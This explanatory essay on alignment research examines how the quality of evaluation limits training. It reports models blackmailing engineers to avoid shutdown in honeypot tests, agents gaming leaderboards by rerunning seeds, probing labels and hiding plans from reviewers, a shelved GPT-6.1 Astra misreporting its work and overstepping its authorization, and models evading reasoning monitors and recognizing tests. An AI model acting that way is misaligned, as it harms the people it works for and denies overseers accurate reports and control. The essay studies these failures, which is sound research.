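Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a way to compare these possibilities. It proposes that we should expect a motivation if the behavior it leads to causes training to select for it. Caring about honesty and caring about one's score can both meet this condition. The chisel metaphor describes how reward changes a model, but not which of the two motivations will result.

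### What selects the values

Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed the argument with Turner at length, made a similar point. Any capable AI's plans have been strongly selected, and in nearly every alignment proposal the information about what is good comes from people. If some of that information is wrong or lost, the AI will plan for something slightly different from what people wanted. Shah thinks this can happen whether the AI has its own values or seeks high grades.

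In his example, a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards an AI for producing them, so the AI may come to value the pictures. She may instead reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. This leads to diamonds at first, but the AI may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

Turner replied that values do not have to be exactly right. In his view, a love of diamonds consists of many separate habits, such as adding diamonds to a plan whenever that is easy, so an AI that lost one habit would still make diamonds. He also argued that if training succeeds, an AI that cares about diamonds makes diamonds, while an AI that cares about grades still tries to fool its grader. Shah answered that he was worried about a complete set of habits directed at the wrong thing, rather than a missing habit. The AI in his example would pursue the wrong thing with all its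 ability.

Byrnes argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. An AI filling the universe with quartz might think it had found a brilliant way to make diamonds, while its programmer would think the AI had exploited a loophole in the concept she tried to teach. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He objects to an AI whose main or only aim is a high grade, not to every use of a grader. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but getting high ratings for fun is not his purpose in life. This distinction clarifies Turner's claim but doesn't show how to avoid teaching the wrong concept.

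Turner's argument is strongest as advice about what to aim for. An AI that wants good outcomes is safer than one that wants good evaluations, and its grader never has to withstand attack by an AI that wants high scores. The objections concern how to train such an AI, and Turner concedes a good deal to them. He agrees that, other things being equal, trainers should reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior. For chess, he would reward winning. He thinks the real difficulty is predicting which values a given series of rewards will produce, and his essay does not offer a method for doing so. One reader accepted his account of reward but drew the opposite lesson, that developers have even less control over the result than they thought.

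Shah also pointed out that better evaluation would still help with instilling values directly, because someone has to notice when a model has acquired a subtly wrong one. Turner's approach therefore doesn't require evaluators to be impossible to fool, but they still have to tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds while the model is learning what to care about.

Even a correct penalty can damage good values. In an example from Turner's essay, an AI that cares about people has orders not to leave its laboratory without permission. To provoke disobedience, its trainers make it believe that someone outside is dying. It leaves to help, and they penalize it. The AI may learn to respect permission, or to care less about dying people. A score shows that something was wrong with the action, but not which of the motives behind it should change.

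### Writing down the reasons

In a written explanation, a developer can state which motive was at fault. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have and gives reasons for most of what it asks for. It generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules don't cover every situation, and they can do harm when a model applies them where they don't serve their purpose.

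Another of Anthropic's reasons is that a model may draw conclusions about itself from a rule. Suppose a model is trained always to recommend professional help when a user brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the user. It might conclude that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people, and behave that way elsewhere. Anthropic still keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, because it considers the harm from a mistake there too great.

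Preferring judgment makes an evaluator's job harder. Any grader can check whether a reply recommended professional help, but deciding whether it showed good judgment about a particular person takes much of the judgment the training is supposed to instill. Anthropic is therefore counting on the values it explains to the model to carry over to cases that no one grades, and its researchers have tested whether they do.

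### Training a model to resist temptation

Kutasov and colleagues began by testing Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave like this are called honeypots. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of situation.

The researchers first tried training on situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as interfering with a competing AI's work. A language model judge discarded every transcript in which the assistant acted unethically. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent.

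The judge had done what the researchers asked, since every example showed an assistant resisting temptation. A more accurate check of the same thing could hardly have helped. The check didn't cover why the assistant resisted or whether it had considered the question at all.

Filtering the transcripts with a preference model worked even less well. This was the reward model Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it should have captured some of what people value in a reply. Kutasov and colleagues believe that, much like Claude at the time, it judged good behavior poorly in these situations. Here the evaluator's quality did limit the training, because its scores failed to pick out the most useful examples.

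The researchers then generated new examples with an instruction added to the assistant's prompt, for example to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and they removed the instruction before training. With the best version of the instruction, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

Two transcripts show what changed. In one, written without an added instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its reply on how the rival endangers vessels, then briefly rules out sabotage because doing so would compromise its integrity. In the other, written with the best instruction, an assistant has a chance to alter performance data that people are using to make an unfair comparison. It agrees that the comparison is unfair, but calls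 altering the data falsification and plans to object openly through the proper channels. Both assistants do the right thing, but only the second explains at any length how to respond to an injustice without cheating.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation, filtered by an AI judge | 30 million | 15% |
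| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Differences in the number of transcripts do not explain these results. When the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, the results were similar.

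The reasons might matter so much because training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues propose. One character might refuse to sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, and another because it could get caught. If both refuse 95 percent of the time, an example of refusing leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the example also includes an explanation that the principled character would give 60 percent of the time and the cautious one 10 percent, it multiplies the odds in favor of the principled character by 6, so two such examples turn even odds into 36 to 1. But if the cautious character is just as likely to give that explanation, including it doesn't change the odds either.

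The drop from 15 to 3 percent may reflect the change of prompt as well as better reasons. GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest solutions after researchers generated them under a prompt that encouraged hacking and then removed the prompt. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse, generating examples under a prompt that encouraged ethical behavior and then removing it. The mismatch between the generation and training prompts may itself have taught the model something. Kutasov and colleagues report a related effect: misbehavior decreased further when they added an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals to the training prompts, ahead of well-behaved replies.

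### Advice to people with a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the temptation instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the AI gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

In one randomly chosen example, a user protects a power grid against cyberattacks. Software must wait for human approval before it takes any defensive step that could affect more than 10 percent of the network's capacity, and attackers have started to exploit the delay. The user asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to choose a number, because it doesn't know the grid and because operators, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It suggests finding out why an automated response once cut off power to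 47,000 customers. It also proposes letting software take easily reversible steps immediately, while people approve anything that could seriously disrupt service.

This is very different from an AI discovering that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the additional training, models that blackmailed the engineer often reasoned that a shutdown would keep them from reaching their assigned goal, and called blackmail an ethical gray area. The training on advice included no examples of an AI handling its own replacement. After it, a model in the same situation listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the company's decision to replace it as legitimate.

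The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other situations. It did better than models trained on the smaller or larger set of test-like scenarios. This matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training data without improving more generally.

To produce the advice data, Claude divided the constitution into sections and invented a difficult request for each one. It drafted, reviewed and improved the user's message, then answered it under an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it compared the whole conversation with the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

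The researchers repeated the training, leaving out one step at a time. When they skipped revising the user's message, the model misbehaved 2 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure. When they skipped the final rewrite, it misbehaved 19 percent of the time. The unrevised answers came from a prompt with an added instruction, so the instruction alone did little here. Nearly all the benefit depended on Claude comparing its answer with a written standard and improving it.

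### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the constitution more broadly. They used synthetic document training, further training on generated texts that resemble pretraining data. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution or showed an AI living up to it. They wanted some documents to be critical or neutral in tone, but any words attributed to Claude had to fit the constitution.

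The researchers tested a base model trained on the documents and then on ordinary chats, as in their story experiment. With a large set of documents that emphasized positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Both figures are much higher than those for the advice experiment, partly because these models had gone through far less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was still falling when the researchers reached 350 million tokens of documents.

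About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, also showed what the researchers call good mental health. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, while a narrator described their thoughts. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations, and none focused on blackmail. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was responsible or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

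Kutasov and colleagues also tested the effect of format by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it than models trained on the chats, but the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models already learn facts from documents, whereas a chat about unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant invents things.

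A model could also memorize the constitution without adopting its values. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite it. But they answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, showed the same difference. These models appear to have learned what Claude is supposed to value without fully identifying with that character.

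For developers, the benefit also has to survive later training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. They gave one only ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the other three on constitutional documents first, then trained one on ordinary data, one on examples of harmless behavior, and one on answers about the model's own values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The improvements from the documents lasted, and reinforcement learning added to them. But these runs covered only harmlessness and did not test what happens when rewards conflict with the constitution, which is Hubinger's worry about long commercial tasks.

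Another experiment improved behavior without changing the standard. The researchers kept the user messages from simple safety chats but added more varied system prompts, which set up the assistant's role, and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. During reinforcement learning, behavior on the honeypot tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin. The wider range of settings may have helped the model learn that the same values apply when it has tools.

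### Rules, more rules and explanations

These experiments favor explanations over bare examples of good conduct, but they don't compare explained values with a thorough set of rules. Li and colleagues made that comparison with model spec midtraining, the method that gave two models different values from the same cheese preferences. Either approach could plausibly work better. A model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. But values can be vague, and detailed rules might cover more cases and leave less room for error.

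The researchers wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules. Another divided each rule into many subrules. The third explained the values and reasons behind each rule, at the same length as the version with subrules. They then applied the method to Qwen models, using equal amounts of training data for each spec.

Both the subrules and the explanations reduced harmful actions in the email-agent tests. Some models trained on bare rules justified such actions by reinterpreting their own safety policies as permitting them. Li and colleagues call this policy misuse.

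| What the spec contained | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked better than subrules, although the difference was small for Qwen3, where misuse was already uncommon. Explaining why a rule exists may make it harder for a model to turn the rule against its purpose. The result supports Anthropic's preference for explaining values, but it covers only a few rules, one family of models and one kind of temptation. Detailed subrules also helped, and an outside evaluator can more easily check whether a model is following them.

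### Judging reasons instead of actions

The model trained on advice behaved better when faced with its own replacement, even though nobody had graded how it would respond. This should be impossible if evaluator quality sets a ceiling on what training can instill, because the available evaluators were poor judges of such situations. The preference model was a bad filter, and the rewriter was Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22 percent of tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on its own rewritten advice reduced that figure to about 1 percent.

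The rewriter succeeded because it had an easier task than the model in the test. It could consult a relevant section of the constitution, had no goal of its own at stake and had time to revise. The training seems to have carried this better judgment over to situations where the model faced temptation. This resembles the weak-to-strong experiments, in which labels brought out knowledge that a student model already had.

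But the training still depended on evaluation. People wrote the constitution and decided that accepting replacement is the right response. Claude then judged whether each answer fitted the constitution, and its rewriting accounted for most of the improvement. The reasons in the model's training examples were judged instead of its actions. If the constitution is wrong about something, or Claude consistently misreads a passage, the same mistake will appear throughout the data.

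An AI judge can easily tell whether an assistant in a transcript committed blackmail, but it is harder to tell whether an argument is sound, and harder still to tell whether the model acts because of that argument. In the honeypot and advice experiments, the reasons were explanations written for the reader, with the models' extended thinking turned off. A model could learn to write admirable explanations that don't guide what it does. The low rate of misbehavior in the honeypot tests is evidence that this didn't happen there, but outside the tests, developers have to rely mainly on the explanations.

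Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how well they work as models become more capable. Other companies might get different results with their own models and training systems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but the researchers say their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action. They also don't fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats.

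They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards when training tasks encourage it. To prevent that, developers also need rewards that are consistent with the constitution. A document can explain why an AI should not cheat, but if later coding tasks keep rewarding programs that cheat their tests, the model gets two conflicting lessons. The experiments did not test which lesson would last.

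## Who judges the training method

Kutasov and colleagues compared their datasets by testing the finished models, and the dataset of advice to users did best. No one graded the models on those tests during training, but the researchers used the results to judge which dataset looked best. If the tests had missed some kind of misbehavior, the researchers could have picked a method that left it in place or made it worse.

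The confirmation reading is about this choice. Evaluator quality limits how far developers can trust a training method, even if the resulting model is better than they can tell.

### The outermost loop

In an online discussion of why an AI's abilities might generalize further than its alignment, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the real feedback signal is whatever developers use to find problems, such as test results or user complaints, because it determines which training methods they keep. This signal drives the outermost loop, in which people build a system, examine it and build the next one. Developers who train on human approval know that approval is a flawed signal, but they often say they will notice how it fails, fix the problem and try again. Wentworth considers the signal they would rely on to notice failures flawed too, since people often cannot tell that something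 went wrong even in hindsight.

Suppose a company tries ten training recipes and keeps the one whose model draws the fewest complaints. Users who think antibiotics cure the flu don't complain about a model that agrees with them. Even if none of the recipes rewards flattery, the company will tend to keep one that happened to produce a lot of it.

Turner objected that reward doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because it only has to shape a model's values. Wentworth answered that for a developer who uses reward this way, the relevant signal is whatever she uses to judge how well the shaping went. After they talked in person, Turner agreed that developers cannot solve alignment by treating the model as a black box and checking whether it behaves well. He also agreed that training one agent after another, and adjusting the process according to how aligned each one seems, won't solve it without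 substantial theory to interpret the evidence. He considered this claim substantially different from Wentworth's original comment.

Another participant doubted that human feedback is so poor, arguing that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, where mistakes are not catastrophic. People reliably say that they do not want to be killed. But they have to understand the main consequences of a plan before they can object to it, and the participant hoped that debate and other AI assistance would help them understand these.

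Wentworth replied that training an assistant to help people judge requires a signal for what helps, and that signal comes from the same people. He also pointed out that real deceivers sometimes beat the people trying to expose them. His reply leaves open whether people would recognize a catastrophe when it happens. Even if they would, developers choosing a training method have to identify which method would lead to one while the model still behaves well.

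### Picking the best of a hundred methods

Even an unbiased test can mislead developers who use it to choose a training method. Suppose they test 100 equally good methods, and the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method will look about 12.5 points better than it is.

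Developers can largely solve this problem with a held-out evaluation, which they don't use to train models or to choose a method. The winning method's luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the held-out one, so on average its score there falls to that of the other methods.

This protection lasts only as long as nobody uses the held-out test to choose a winner. If developers run ten finalists on it and report the best result, the winner again looks better than it is, this time by about 7.7 points. This can happen even if no model ever trains on the test's questions. Machine learning researchers call a test used for such choices a validation set, and use "test set" only for one that plays no part in them.

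A fresh test also removes only luck. Suppose the methods differ in how aligned their models are, with a standard deviation of 3 points. They also differ, with a standard deviation of 4 points, in how well their models do on this kind of test for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as recognizing a test and behaving well for its duration. With the same random error as before, the best of 100 methods would on average have this lead over the average method:

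| Source of the winner's lead | First test | Fresh test of the same kind | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Looking good on such tests | 6 points | 6 points | 0 |
| Luck | 9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 points | 9 points | 3 points |

Testing has helped, since the chosen method really is 3 points better than average. But the improvement measured on the fresh test is three times as large, and more tests of the same kind would give the same result. Developers would need a different kind of test to detect the overestimate. OpenAI had no such test for the GPT-4o update, because its user trial relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward.

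### Automated auditing

In January 2026, Leike called automated auditing the best available measure of how aligned a model is, though he also called it "very imperfect". Researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to get the target model to misbehave, and a separate judge model grades what happened.

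By this measure, Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much more aligned than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike notes that fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions also show improvement. This makes it less likely that the progress is a quirk of one auditing tool, although a model that behaves well only where people look would also do well on all of these measures.

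These results are harder to interpret when models recognize tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found and removed a training dataset that caused much of this awareness. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse, so Leike has some reason to think that awareness explains little of the progress. He does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

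Some tests have also become too easy. After Anthropic added a few kinds of targeted training data, misbehavior in tests like the email-agent scenarios fell to essentially zero, and it has stayed there since Sonnet 4.5. A test that every new model passes cannot help developers choose between training methods, even if the methods differ in ways that matter.

For now, people can read the transcripts and check whether an audit's scores make sense. Leike expects this to change once models act in ways that people do not understand. Alignment work would then feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Hill-climbing means making changes and keeping those that raise a score. In the example above, developers would see the total in each column but could not work out the rows.

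### Agents that search for training methods

AI agents can try far more methods than people can, which makes the quality of the final test more important. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, using labels from a teacher model about an eighth its size. They worked in parallel, proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum.

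The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time, which the researchers acknowledge turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct answers to questions with only two possible answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. A cap on submissions prevented such tricks only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

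In the mathematics and coding versions of the task, some agents bypassed the weak teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks. The held-out test failed to catch some of the shortcuts because the patterns they relied on also held in the test data, even though the researchers had chosen that data to be unlike the training data.

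The researchers therefore used chat preferences for the search and kept mathematics and coding to check the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best human-tuned result. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. This method relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

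Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and preference data. The improvement was half a point, which is within random error. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's own preferences, asking for a one-token choice between two answers, was too crude. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with.

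The agents made fast progress because the researchers had correct labels and could score every attempt. Weak-to-strong training is meant for cases where nobody has such labels. A method that works on chat, mathematics and coding is a reasonable candidate for those cases, but developers could not score it there. Without labels, the failure with Sonnet 4 would also have been much harder to notice. Anthropic suggests that evaluation, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

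### Ten failures and a withheld benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used stronger safeguards. The study gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents searched for a training method that improved scores on three to five public benchmarks. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

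The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract answers one at a time. They also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result. On each benchmark, a method's score was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The researchers combined these percentages with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 55 percent but the geometric mean is only 32 percent.

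The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. Some of these resembled the visible benchmarks much less than others did. The table shows six of the ten failures, with Chen and colleagues' figures for the gap closed on the visible benchmarks.

| Failure | Gap closed | How the withheld benchmark differed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
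| Deception | 82% | A new dataset with different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Privacy violation | 57% | The same benchmark, but a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with users who push back over several turns |

For all ten failures, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

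For each failure, the researchers then picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the withheld benchmark. Because this made the benchmark a validation set, they used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, as the final test. An AI auditor invented new scenarios, and a judge scored the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

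This is better evidence than the April result and makes luck an unlikely explanation, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods and its scenarios did not copy the benchmarks. But the benchmarks and the audit shared a definition of each failure, since the researchers instructed the auditor to elicit the behavior that the benchmarks measured. Both could therefore miss any form of deception outside that definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so both roles had the same blind spots.

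A check for side effects can miss damage even when it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten drops in ten comparisons suggest a real decline, even though some comparisons share a baseline.

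### How the agents compared with people

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures that these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception and people closed 20 percent. But the first figure averages the best method from each run, while the second averages all the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent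 better than the best human one.

Some agents tried to exploit random error in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. In its reasoning, one agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The only cheating attempt to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky rerun. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

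In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

Here the agent used Petri to guide its search, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The score also covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic has to align a released model in many other respects, such as political bias. The experiment shows that an agent can improve a measured score with only 2,400 examples, but not that those examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

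The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Failures that appear only after days of agent work would be slow and expensive to measure, so alignment could fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which failures the next generation will have, using earlier generations as examples. They also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, though a person or monitor would still have to notice those transcripts first.

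### A failure that testing caught

Developers can also have a test that detects a problem but no training method that removes it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own testing, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

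Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which making a model more persistent can conflict with keeping it within its authorization.

Training can favor behavior that the same company's tests would count as a failure. Suppose that finishing a task without permission earns 1 point, and that the training monitor deducts 2 points when it detects the violation. If it detects a third of violations, overstepping still earns 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 points on average. Before release, a slower review of complete transcripts might catch nearly all the violations. These numbers are invented, and the reports do not establish what caused the behavior, but a company can examine a finished model much more closely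 than it can examine every attempt in training.

The evaluation kept a worse model from the public but did not produce a better one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and continue with further reinforcement learning. This creates a problem, because each revision that developers make in response to a test makes a later pass on that test less informative.

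In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

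OpenAI made these comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much of the shelved model's problem remained, but they do make the stable alignment scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz goes further and takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve.

### Evaluating alignment research itself

The agents in both of Anthropic's studies had a number to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no such number. They think an automated research program must eventually produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming against its developers. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that when it puts the risk at 1 percent,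 the AI turns out to be scheming about one time in a hundred.

Developers cannot check such an estimate by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and seeing what it does. Researchers therefore have to target substitutes they can measure, such as honesty. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading assessment without intending to sabotage the work, because human judgment of such research is systematically flawed.

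Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), although he also regards evaluation as a central obstacle. He expects the most success with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. Much alignment research is ordinary science of this kind, in which researchers test a theory's predictions by experiment. Conceptual research, such as judging a plan for keeping a new kind of AI safe, is harder to evaluate because people mostly have to rely on thought and argument. Carlsmith, a philosopher, considers the record of that approach poor.

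He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. Researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether reviewers with AI help find them. They could also study how well models generalize from work that people can check. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones with known answers. The results would indicate how far to trust the model on problems that nobody can check.

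This kind of evidence is reliable only if the model isn't trying to mislead the researchers. A scheming model could perform well on every problem they can check and sabotage the others, so Carlsmith thinks developers must first rule out scheming or find a way to detect it. Doing either also requires an evaluation they can trust.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields also having trouble evaluating AI's work. Companies want AI to do biology and economics, so they should invest heavily in solving the problem. Byrnes objects that most commercial work doesn't depend on expert evaluation, because its failures eventually become obvious. People notice when code only appears to work, and a company with a bad head of marketing sees that customers aren't coming.

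In Byrnes's example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. She waits a year after the withdrawal while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. If the AI cares about the reward and cannot yet seize the button, she can profit from its work even if she cannot judge its individual decisions. Carlsmith had argued that such distant rewards are a slow and scarce source of training signal. Byrnes replied that people reached the moon without first training on moon landings.

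If Byrnes is right, companies could automate much of the economy without developing the evaluations that alignment needs. His objection doesn't rule out Carlsmith's experimental program, but it weakens the expectation that companies will fund it for commercial reasons. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay applies the same reasoning to AI research. Companies can eventually judge capabilities work by the revenue it brings in, and they can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment researchers have to rely on human judgment that may be wrong, and they may not get another attempt after the worst failures.
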